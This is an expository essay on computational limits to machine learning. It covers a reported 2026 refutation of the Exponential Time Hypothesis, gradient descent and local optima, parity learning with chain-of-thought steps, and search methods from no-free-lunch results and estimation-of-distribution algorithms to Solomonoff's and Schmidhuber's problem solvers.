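The last barrier is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference among hypotheses. No learner is best on all possible problems, but for any computable function a suitable learner exists. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would have to rule out every bias that might suit it, including those nobody has thought of. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good enough bias, and does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is achievable.

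Even if nobody can write down the distribution of human behaviour, engineers need a method that works for every distribution only if they need a guarantee in advance. In practice they can try a method on real data and see whether it works, which is how people found out that convolutional networks suit images. A 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* restates the intractability claim, so the argument is still in circulation. Guerzhoy's objection to the original proof seems to me mathematically correct, and it makes the theorem another result about arbitrary distributions.

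### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results for learning assumed more than P ≠ NP, and one of those extra assumptions failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that gives n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and asks whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. P ≠ NP requires only that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

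On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about complexity theory. For n variables and m clauses, it is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n/√log n),

where each O stands for a constant factor that does not depend on n or m. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. The algorithm also works for clauses of any fixed length, and it counts the solutions as well as finding out whether there are any. It refutes the strong version of ETH too, which said that for long enough clauses almost no saving over 2ⁿ was possible.

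An internal Claude model found a second algorithm, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The refutation of ETH removes the support for a learning result by Koch, Strassle and Tan. According to *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023), they showed that if ETH holds even for algorithms that use random choices, no PAC learner that returns its hypothesis as an OR of ANDs can learn decision trees of size s in time of roughly n^(log log s). The refutation covers that version of ETH too, because such algorithms are allowed to make no random choices. The lost bound was modest.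 With n and s both at 1,000, and ignoring constants, it is about ten billion steps, or ten seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

The other results in this section rest on different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest: three-node networks | P ≠ NP | None |
| Kearns and Valiant: formulas and shallow circuits | Factoring or a related problem is hard | None |
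| Vardi: juntas and decision trees | Learning with errors is hard | None |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: arbitrary distributions | No fast randomised algorithm solves all of NP | None |
| Koch, Strassle and Tan: decision trees | ETH with random choices | Loses its support |

Bounds that did assume ETH may survive in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It amounts to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. Under this hypothesis, many lower bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent, but it cannot separate bounds whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor. Whether a particular bound on learning survives therefore depends on the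 details of its proof.

The episode should still lower confidence in this kind of conjecture a little. Researchers believed ETH partly because decades of work had produced no faster algorithm, and they believe P ≠ NP and the security of codes partly for the same reason. Proofs that rest on no conjecture would settle the matter, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) says they are far beyond current techniques for general models of computation.

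### Subexponential but still infeasible

An algorithm that runs in less than exponential time can still be too slow to use in practice. For illustration, an algorithm that needs 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be faster than the new 3-SAT algorithms. At n = 1,000, its exponent is about 100 instead of 1,000, which reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰¹ to 1.6 × 10³⁰. A computer that did 10²⁰ steps a second would still need about 500 years. At n = 2,000, it would need about 2.5 × 10²⁷ years.

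The real bound is much worse. Even if the hidden constant in its exponent were 1, the exponent at n = 1,000 would be about 1,050, so the bound would exceed the running time of exhaustive search. It would drop below that only once n passed 65,536, and the actual constants are far larger. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the visible universe.

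Improvements have not brought the threshold near practical sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates the input size at which the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, the paper lowers this threshold from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold remains at about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built on the same grid construction could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a new idea.

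### Worst cases and typical cases

The gap between growth rates and practice also matters for an argument by Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, he argued that complexity makes a sudden explosion of machine intelligence very unlikely, because most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. His example was computational chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

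Suppose designing a mind is like that, so that a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of design effort, and a designer's effort is proportional to its own intelligence. An AI of intelligence 2, built by a team of intelligence 1, could then design a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of its own. In a follow-up post, Naam used a more generous starting point, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows with the square of intelligence, each generation has twice the square root of the previous one's intelligence, so the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and levels off at 4. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last, without limit. Naam noted that these calculations leave out gains from new hardware over time.

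In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies to Naam by breaking the general argument into steps. On this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. This advantage brings it only slightly greater rewards and has only small long-term consequences. Gwern thinks every step is questionable or false.

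The first reply is that worst cases are not typical. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, such as 3-SAT, handle planning problems with millions of variables and clauses, and engineers routinely use these programs in computer security and theorem proving.

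Approximation also helps. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible route. Removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computation, and few users would notice the difference.

Specialised methods can reduce the computation further by exploiting what is known about their inputs. A general method for sorting n items by comparing them takes time proportional to n log n, but if the items are numbers in a limited range, a specialised method takes time proportional to n. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins, although Naam mentioned protein folding as exponentially difficult in some cases. AlphaFold 2 can specialise because it only has to handle the sort of amino acid chains that evolution has produced, rather than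 every conceivable chain.

Gwern's final point about running time is that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate even though one has better code, specialised chips and a million times as many processors. Extra computing power increases the size of problem an agent can solve much more under n² growth than under 2ⁿ growth. Constant factors are therefore a good answer to Naam's n² difficulty, but if difficulty is exponential, the case for AI has to rely on typical inputs, approximation and specialisation instead.

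Those replies do not work for every problem. Breaking a good cipher is hard for nearly all keys, so aiming only for the typical case does not help a learner, and Kearns and Valiant's result rules out a rough approximation too. But people cannot learn to read ciphertext from examples either. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines, since any limit on digital computation might plausibly apply to brains as well. To overtake people, machines would need only heuristics that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us.

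## Whether local optima are good enough

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best hypothesis, or even a good one. The third premise is that the local optima it reaches are good enough anyway. They usually are good enough on the training data, at least in large networks. How well they predict new data depends on the rule that generated the data, and gradient descent fails to learn some very simple rules unless the intermediate steps are labeled.

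### How gradient descent moves

Each step of gradient descent replaces the current weights w with w − η∇E(w). The gradient ∇E(w) lists how fast the error E rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, takes about three times as much computation as calculating the network's output once. Testing each weight separately would require calculating the output a billion times for a network with a billion weights. Practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. This reduces the computation needed for each step and adds some randomness.

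Even the earlier puzzle with a single multiplier k shows that the outcome depends on both the method and the landscape. The error has valleys at 2 and about −1.71, with a ridge between them at about −0.29. If η is 0.01, a search from −3 gets stuck in the valley at −1.71. If η is 0.05, the slope at −3 is steep enough that the first step lands at 0.5, beyond the ridge, and the search ends at 2. A search from 0 reaches 2 with either learning rate.

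### Saddle points and very wide networks

A point where the gradient is zero traps the search only if the error curves upwards in every direction. If the error curves downwards in one direction, the point is a saddle point, and the search can leave in that direction. Suppose each direction had an independent 50 per cent chance of curving upwards. With 20 weights, about one in a million of these points would trap the search, and with a million weights almost none would.

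The coin-toss argument assumes that directions are independent, which they are not in real networks. In *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014), Yann Dauphin and colleagues made a more careful argument from the statistical physics of random landscapes. They also located flat points in small networks and found that those with higher error had more downward directions. If this holds generally, most local minima have low error, and getting stuck in one does little harm. Saddle points can still slow training, because the error barely changes near them.

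In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Simon Du and colleagues proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer reach zero training error. The proof assumes that no two inputs point in the same direction and that the number of hidden units is at least on the order of the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constants. With so many units, each weight needs to change very little. For such small changes, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, and the squared error of a linear function has no local minimum worse than the global one. Later proofs need much less width but assume more about the data.

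*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) extends a theorem of this kind for recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. The theorem covers prediction on new data as well as training error. It assumes that only the recurrent weights change during training and that the width exceeds some polynomial in the number of training steps and the sequence length. The number of training steps required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that any one output depends on.

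Zero training error by itself is weak evidence that a network has found a general rule. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the pictures in a standard collection, and ordinary image networks still learned to reproduce nearly all the labels. There was no rule to find, so the networks had memorised the labels.

The convergence proofs also tend to describe networks that learn less well than real ones. A network whose weights hardly move cannot develop new features, which are the intermediate quantities it calculates from its inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, show that a network with fixed features must be enormous to handle every rule of a certain simple kind. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) notes that networks that learn features can learn the same rules from fewer examples.

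### Where bad optima remain

One of the simplest bad local optima comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network is a single unit, y = max(0, wx), and the data are (1, 1) and (2, 2). At w = 1 the total squared error is 0. At any negative w the unit outputs 0 for both examples, so the error is 1² + 2² = 5 and the slope is zero, which leaves a search that follows the slope stuck. If ten such units added their outputs, and each weight was equally likely to start positive or negative, all ten would be stuck only about one time in a thousand.

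In *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir identified less obvious local optima that can trap training. They generated data with a network of 6 to 20 ReLU units and trained a second network of the same size to copy it. A perfect copy was possible, but training often ended at a worse solution, and they confirmed with a computer-assisted proof that these solutions were true local optima. Such failures became much rarer when the second network had slightly more units than it needed.

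Blum and Rivest's theorem about three-node networks gives a general reason to expect such failures in small networks of fixed design. Engineers mostly avoid the problem by making networks larger than necessary. Theorists have therefore recently turned to studying which rules gradient descent can learn and how long learning takes, usually with parity as the test case.

### Why a partial guess is worthless

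A parity rule depends on a secret set of k out of n bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of those bits are 1. Suppose the secret set is bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1 and 2. The guess gives the right label when bit 3 is 0 and the wrong one when bit 3 is 1. On random inputs it is right exactly 50 per cent of the time, no better than a guess that shares no bits with the secret set.

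Any other wrong guess also fails whenever the bits that belong to only one of the two sets contain an odd number of ones, which happens half the time. The score therefore stays at 50 per cent until the guess is exactly right, so a step-by-step search has no gradual improvement to follow.

For n = 100 and k = 10 there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. A computer that tested a billion a second would need almost five hours. With k = 50 there are about 10²⁹ sets, and the same computer would need three trillion years. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, because each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets. Sixty examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right set of ten.

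Gradient descent has the same difficulty because the gradient is an average over examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use a theorem that limits how much this average can depend on the secret set. If the slopes of the network's output with respect to its parameters have a typical size of at most F, the variance of the gradient across H equally likely sets is at most F²/H. With 1.7 × 10¹³ sets, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret set is typically no more than about a four-millionth of F. Averaging over B examples leaves random noise of up to roughly F/√B, so B might have to reach trillions before that part could be distinguished from the noise.

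*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) gives a more general bound for any method that learns only from such averages. If the method uses T averages, each with an error of up to τ, then T/τ² must be at least of the order of nᵏ.

However, parity is easy for a different kind of method, Gaussian elimination, which is the schoolbook way to solve simultaneous equations. Each example is a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown for whether each of the n bits is in the set. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in about n³ steps, or a million for n = 100, whatever the value of k. It fails if some labels are wrong. The best known algorithm for this noisy version of parity takes 2^O(n/log n) steps when the set contains a fixed share of the n bits, according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026).

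The bounds for gradient descent also have exceptions. Wies and colleagues point out that SGD can learn parity efficiently from complicated, non-random starting weights, but a person has then done much of the search by choosing those weights.

### Experiments on parity

Barak and colleagues trained 15 configurations of simple networks to compute the parity of k bits out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. With at least one learning rate, every configuration reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose suddenly.

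Barak and colleagues traced the sudden rise to a small difference in the gradient. At the start of training, the weights on bits in the secret set tend to have slightly larger slopes than the others. Repeated steps amplify this difference until the right bits dominate, long before the error falls noticeably. In the case they analyse, detecting the difference takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. The timing also suggests that the rise isn't a lucky guess, since a random search sometimes succeeds almost at once and none of a million runs did.

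These successes were on small problems. There are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, so exhaustive search would also have been quick, and Barak and colleagues found that training time grew more steeply on larger problems. Later experiments have used similar sizes. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) used at most 4 bits out of 50, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) used 3 out of 40.

Ordinary training fails when the secret set is larger. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to compute the parity of a secret set of 16 bits out of 32. It had learned nothing after more than two million steps, although there are only about 600 million possible sets.

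In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that a slightly noisy form of gradient descent, applied to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fails on every fixed parity above a minimal size, including the parity of all the bits. The usual bounds show only that for any given method, some parity must be hard, which leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the parity being secret. The new result rules out that explanation for these networks.

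### Labelling the steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data includes intermediate results. Suppose the secret set is ten of 100 input bits, and each example comes with nine labels instead of one. The first labels give the parity of two input bits, later ones combine two earlier values, and the ninth is the answer. To explain a label, a learner has to find the right pair among at most 108 values (the 100 input bits and up to eight earlier labels), which form 5,778 pairs. Finding the pairs for all nine labels takes at most about 52,000 tests, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ for finding the whole set at once.

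Gradient descent benefits in the same way. Suppose each example scores +1 if a pair predicts its label correctly and −1 if not. Over 100,000 examples, the right pair scores 100,000, while a wrong pair typically scores within a few hundred of zero because its successes and failures nearly cancel. Kim and Suzuki prove that this signal is strong enough for a simplified transformer to learn any parity in one gradient step, given somewhat more than n² examples. Their proof uses teacher forcing, in which each step receives the correct earlier results during training instead of the network's own.

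The experiments tested parities of up to 32 out of 64 bits. A network trained only on final answers never improved. A second network had labels for every step but worked from its own earlier results, and its final answers never improved either, because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. Teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier results during training, solved the problem. So did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

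Wies and colleagues prove the much broader result that a wide enough recurrent network can learn any function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data includes the right intermediate steps. Every such function has a logic circuit of polynomial size. If the data gives the output of every gate, each label depends on only a few earlier values, and the network can learn the function in polynomial time. This holds even for functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn from final answers alone. But someone must already have the circuit to label every gate.

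Some rules give the learner intermediate signals. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, a parity is a product such as x₁x₂x₃. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ involves the same three bits, but a learner can first notice the effect of x₁, then x₂, then x₃. *The Kinetics of Training* describes theorems about rules like this, called staircases. If each term adds at most one new input, the number of examples SGD needs is proportional to d, the number of inputs. If the learner must find ℓ new inputs at once, SGD takes about d^(ℓ−1) steps for ℓ of 2 or more. With 1,000 inputs and ignoring constants, the staircase takes about 1,000 examples and the three-bit parity about a million steps. Researchers have proved the d^(ℓ−1) estimate only in special settings and conjecture that it holds for ordinary SGD.

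A network can stop writing out the steps once it has learned from them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on parity with all the steps, then remove them one level at a time. For a set of 32 bits, this takes five stages, and the transformer then gives the answer directly. The proof relies on a simplified design that specifies which values each layer uses. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a single-layer transformer.

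The transformer could represent the parity rule all along, so a good set of weights existed. The steps made it possible to reach those weights through small improvements.

### Where the steps come from

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Models get many of these steps from people, who write out proofs, calculations and explanations. A chain of thought lets the model use more computation, and training on such chains breaks a hard search into easier ones.

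A few worked examples may be enough. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences showed the steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million sequences, the model's most likely response was still a guess without steps, which was right half the time. They then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, and accuracy quickly rose to 100 per cent, even when they rewarded only the final answer.

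Before the switch, the model wrote out the steps in about a quarter of its random samples, and those samples were correct. If training keeps only the responses with a correct answer, it keeps all of the worked responses and half of the guesses, so the odds of a worked response double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. The doubling cannot start if the model never produces a worked response, which is why the paper's theorem requires that worked examples are not exponentially rare.

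Easy problems can sometimes replace worked examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that has to follow a chain of links to its end and receives a reward only for naming the right endpoint. The transformer learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training problems start near the end. Without those problems, even exponentially long training leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.

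A reward for the final answer is also a poor check on the reasoning steps. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) points out that in the parity task, a chain of reasoning that uses a wrong bit still gives the right answer half the time.

The third premise therefore depends heavily on the training data. Gradient descent reaches good optima when the data allows a series of small gains, whether from the rule itself, from worked steps or from easier problems. Nobody can supply worked steps for an unsolved problem, so the learner has to find them by some other search.

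### Gradient descent as a search for programs

Gradient descent may also do well on ordinary data because simple rules occupy more of the space it searches. Lucius bases the comparison between deep learning and Solomonoff induction on this idea.

Suppose a network's weights take 1,000 bits to write down. If one function needs specific values for 100 of those bits and the rest can take any value, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the weights produce it. If another function needs specific values for 110 bits, only 2⁸⁹⁰ settings do. If all settings are equally likely beforehand, the simpler function is about 1,000 times as probable, which is the same advantage Solomonoff induction gives to a program ten bits shorter. The programs a network can represent are also fast, because a network performs a limited number of operations each time it runs.

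*Proof idea*, the sketch Lucius posted in 2025, applies this to a learner that uses Bayes' rule. In the sketch, part of a transformer simulates a small general-purpose computer, and the remaining weights store a program for it. A shorter program leaves more weights free, so the learner gives it more probability.

In the comments, Lucius gave a provisional limit on how much worse this learner predicts than the best efficient program. The limit is a fixed amount for the simulated computer plus f × (9/2 + 5d/2) for each bit of the program, where f is the number of bits per weight and d is the width of the transformer's internal representation. With 8-bit weights and a width of 1,000, each bit of the program adds about 20,000. Lucius considered the construction very inefficient and thought a better one might reduce the factor in brackets to 1, but had no proof.

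One commenter doubted that the argument had anything special to do with program length. For any countable set of hypotheses, a Bayesian learner's total error has an upper limit that depends on the starting probability of the true hypothesis, whether or not that probability reflects simplicity. If the weights vary continuously, the limit also grows with the amount of data, and how fast it grows depends on the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Lucius replied that giving all weights equal probability already favours short programs, so simplicity need not be added by hand. The two nearly agreed that program length probably gives an upper limit on the learning coefficient, which could be much lower.

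In the earlier dialogue, Dmitry Vaintrob objected that gradient descent finds a solution only if a series of small changes leads to it from a typical starting point. Lucius agreed, and called the original account a simplified story. A further comment on the dialogue also questioned the Bayesian half. Its author suspected, from rough calculations, that infinitely wide networks generalise poorly even when they follow Bayes' rule, because they do not learn intermediate quantities. If so, a preference for simple functions would have to come partly from the network's design and how it trains.

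Bayesian learners and gradient descent differ clearly on parity. Specifying which 10 of 100 input bits matter takes about 44 bits, so the rule is a short program, and it runs quickly. A Bayesian learner that gave this rule a reasonable starting probability would need perhaps a few hundred examples, while gradient descent on the same weights could need trillions. Gradient descent also succeeds if the examples include the intermediate steps, even though this doesn't change the number of weight settings that compute the parity. That number therefore cannot by itself explain what gradient descent learns.

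## How a statistical model of the hypotheses speeds up search

The fourth premise is that a learned probability distribution over hypotheses can guide a search to a good hypothesis quickly. How much it helps depends on how much the problems have in common, and no such distribution can help on every problem.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the scores, and each candidate scores 1 in four of them. If we test A first and it scores 1, then B scores 1 in two of the four remaining cases, and so does C. The first result doesn't help us choose what to test next, so all rules for choosing the next candidate perform equally well on average, provided they never test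 a candidate twice.

The theorem assumes that all assignments of scores are equally likely or, more generally, that shuffling the scores among the candidates doesn't change how likely a problem is. Almost all of these assignments have no pattern. If the candidates are 300-bit strings, writing down a typical assignment would take 2³⁰⁰ bits, which by one estimate is more than the visible universe could store. So any problem a person can state in a page is a rare exception. Schmidhuber makes a similar reply in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* and adds that teachers usually set sequences of related tasks.

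On patternless problems, every method finds high-ranking candidates quickly. In any large space, 459 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding a candidate in the top 1 per cent. But a high-ranking candidate isn't necessarily good. If only one string in 10³⁰ is a valid proof, for example, nearly all the strings in the top 1 per cent are invalid. Finding high-ranking candidates quickly therefore doesn't support the third premise, that a good local optimum is enough.

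A search method can therefore do better than chance only if it suits the problems it is used on. People can design that fit into the method, as the designers of convolutional networks did for images, or the method can learn from its own results.

### Learning from the best half

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms learn in this way. They keep a probability distribution over candidates and adjust it after each round of tests. Krejca and Witt (2018), in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, describe them as a more recent alternative to evolutionary algorithms, which make new candidates by altering and combining good ones.

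Suppose the candidates are 20-bit strings, and the score is the number of bits that match a secret string. A simple version works like this:

1. Give every bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1.
2. Sample 1,000 strings with these chances and score them.
3. Keep the best 500.
4. Set each bit's chance of being 1 to the fraction of the kept strings in which it is 1.
5. Return to step 2.

If the secret string is all ones, a random string has ten correct bits on average, and the best half of the strings average about 11.8. Each bit in the second round therefore has about a 59 per cent chance of being correct.

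| Round | Chance that a bit is correct | Chance that a string is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 59% | 1 in 41,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 | 76% | 1 in 250 |
| 5 | 84% | 1 in 36 |

A perfect string will probably turn up by the fourth round, after about 4,000 tests. Trying every string in order would take about 524,000 tests on average. But this problem is so easy that flipping one bit at a time and keeping each change that raises the score would take only 21 tests. A statistical model is more useful when the effect of one bit depends on other bits.

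### When separate frequencies mislead

Another scoring rule divides the 20 bits into four blocks of five. A block of five ones scores 5. Any other block scores 4 minus its number of ones, so five zeros score 4 and four ones score 0. The best string is still all ones, which scores 20. Researchers call this a trap function, and it is deceptive because most of the evidence favors zeros. In random strings, a block scores 2 on average if its first bit is 0, but only about 1.4 if its first bit is 1.

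The simple algorithm falls into the trap. After one round of selection, the frequency of ones drops from 50 to about 44 per cent, and keeps falling until nearly every string is all zeros. The all-zeros string scores 16, and flipping any one bit lowers the score, so it is a local optimum. Larger samples wouldn't help, because the drop is not due to chance.

Yet the sample does contain evidence in favour of blocks of five ones, which make up 3.1 per cent of all blocks in the first round and 6.0 per cent of those in the best half, where they are the most common pattern. The algorithm loses this information when it reduces the strings to a separate frequency for each bit. If each bit has a 44 per cent chance of being 1, independently of the others, only 1.7 per cent of the blocks in the next round will be all ones. A model that records how often each of the 32 possible patterns occurs in a block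 would produce all-ones blocks 6.0 per cent of the time, and their share would keep rising.

Such a model has to represent which bits depend on each other, and in a real problem the algorithm must find this out. Recording every pattern of the 20 bits would take a table of about a million entries, which would be no better than exhaustive search. Algorithms therefore look for a limited number of dependencies. In a bivariate model, each bit may depend on at most one other, which leaves only 190 pairs to consider. Bayesian networks, which *iBOA* (2008) uses, allow a bit to depend on several others. They can represent a block of five bits but need more data.

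Modelling dependencies between bits also lets an algorithm represent several solutions at once. Suppose a string consists of ten pairs of bits, and its score is the number of pairs whose bits match. There are 1,024 strings with a perfect score, and a bivariate model can represent them all by making the second bit of each pair copy the first. *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima* (2023) explains that when a model stores a separate frequency for each bit, those frequencies soon move towards 0 or 1, which narrows the search to a single solution.

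Researchers disagree about how often the simpler models fail. Lehre and Nguyen, in *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (2019), found that a bivariate algorithm may have a huge advantage on a deceptive function. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) makes the opposing case. Epistasis means that the effect of one bit depends on others. According to the 2023 paper on bivariate algorithms, the advantage may have come from poorly chosen parameters for the simpler method.

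### From strings to programs

In the mid-2000s Moshe Looks applied this approach to programs in a system called MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search. Counting which instruction tends to come fifth in good programs tells us little, because the fifth instruction may do a different job in each one. Programs can also look different and do the same thing, as "x", "x and x" and "not not x" do. MOSES deals with both difficulties by searching around one program at a time:

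1. Take a simple program and rewrite it in a standard form that removes redundant parts.
2. List small variations, such as negating an input, adding a term or replacing "and" with "or". Each variation acts as a knob with a few settings.
3. Search the knob settings with an estimation-of-distribution algorithm that models dependencies between knobs.
4. Take the best programs found as new starting points and return to step 1.

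With 20 knobs that each have two settings, step 3 is a search through 20-bit strings like the ones above. Each position now has a fixed meaning, so its statistics are informative.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with Looks, made MOSES part of his designs for general intelligence, including the open-source project OpenCog, in the hope that one way of learning programs would serve many kinds of task. But statistics about one program's knobs are of little use for the next program, and even less for the next problem. A general learner would also have to apply what it learned on one problem to others.

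### Solved problems as a guide to new ones

Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013, first published in 1986). He started with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and chance of winning. To spend as little as possible before winning, a gambler should first take the bet with the highest chance per dollar. A 10 per cent chance for $1 should come before a 50 per cent chance for $10. If the gambler makes at most these two bets, that order costs $10 on average and the reverse order costs $10.50.

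Each candidate in a search takes some time t to generate and test, and has some probability p of working. Levin search tests candidates roughly in decreasing order of p/t, with p set by program length. Solomonoff allowed p to reflect experience as well, and showed that the search reaches a solution with values t and p in less than time 2t/p. If the probabilities contain everything known about the problem, this is within a factor of two of the fastest possible search. He warned that this did not solve most of AI, because someone still has to get the knowledge into the probabilities.

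One of his examples is learning arithmetic notation from cases such as "35, 41, + : 76" and "8, 9, × : 72". The machine writes programs with seven symbols, three for the inputs and four for add, subtract, multiply and divide. At first every symbol is equally likely, so the program "first input, second input, add" has a probability of 1/343. After many examples, the machine learns that programs nearly always start with the first input and then the second, which raises the probability to about 1/7. Once it also learns that the operation goes with the sign in the problem, the right program has a probability close to 1.

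After each solution, Solomonoff's system would take about as much time again for compression, looking for a shorter description of all its problems and solutions together. Recurring sequences of operations would get short codes, and therefore high probabilities. New solutions that use these sequences would then come earlier in the search. Solomonoff compared this to how Kepler's laws summarised Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets and made Newton's laws easier to find. Compression is itself a search problem, so the system could eventually get better at it too, though a person might have to do it at first.

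Solomonoff had programmed very little of this, and later versions have stayed small. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) reports solving six simple problems in 245 seconds at half a trillion FLOP per second, and notes that the method is useless if updating the probabilities takes more time than it saves. In *Gigamachine* (2017), Özkural added ways to reuse whole solutions and frequent program fragments, and tested them on toy problems.

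### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Updating the probabilities to suit one problem may slow down the search on the next. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, limits this slowdown by spending half its time on programs that begin with its latest successful program and half on fresh ones. An unhelpful old program therefore slows the search by at most a factor of two.

OOPS stores every solution permanently, and later programs can copy and edit these solutions. It also starts running a program before choosing all its instructions, so the early instructions can change the probabilities of later ones and redirect the search for the rest of the program.

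The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks this takes more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. Without earlier training, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier task, writing any number of ones followed by the same number of twos. OOPS solved this in about seven hours and found a general solution to the puzzle about three days later.

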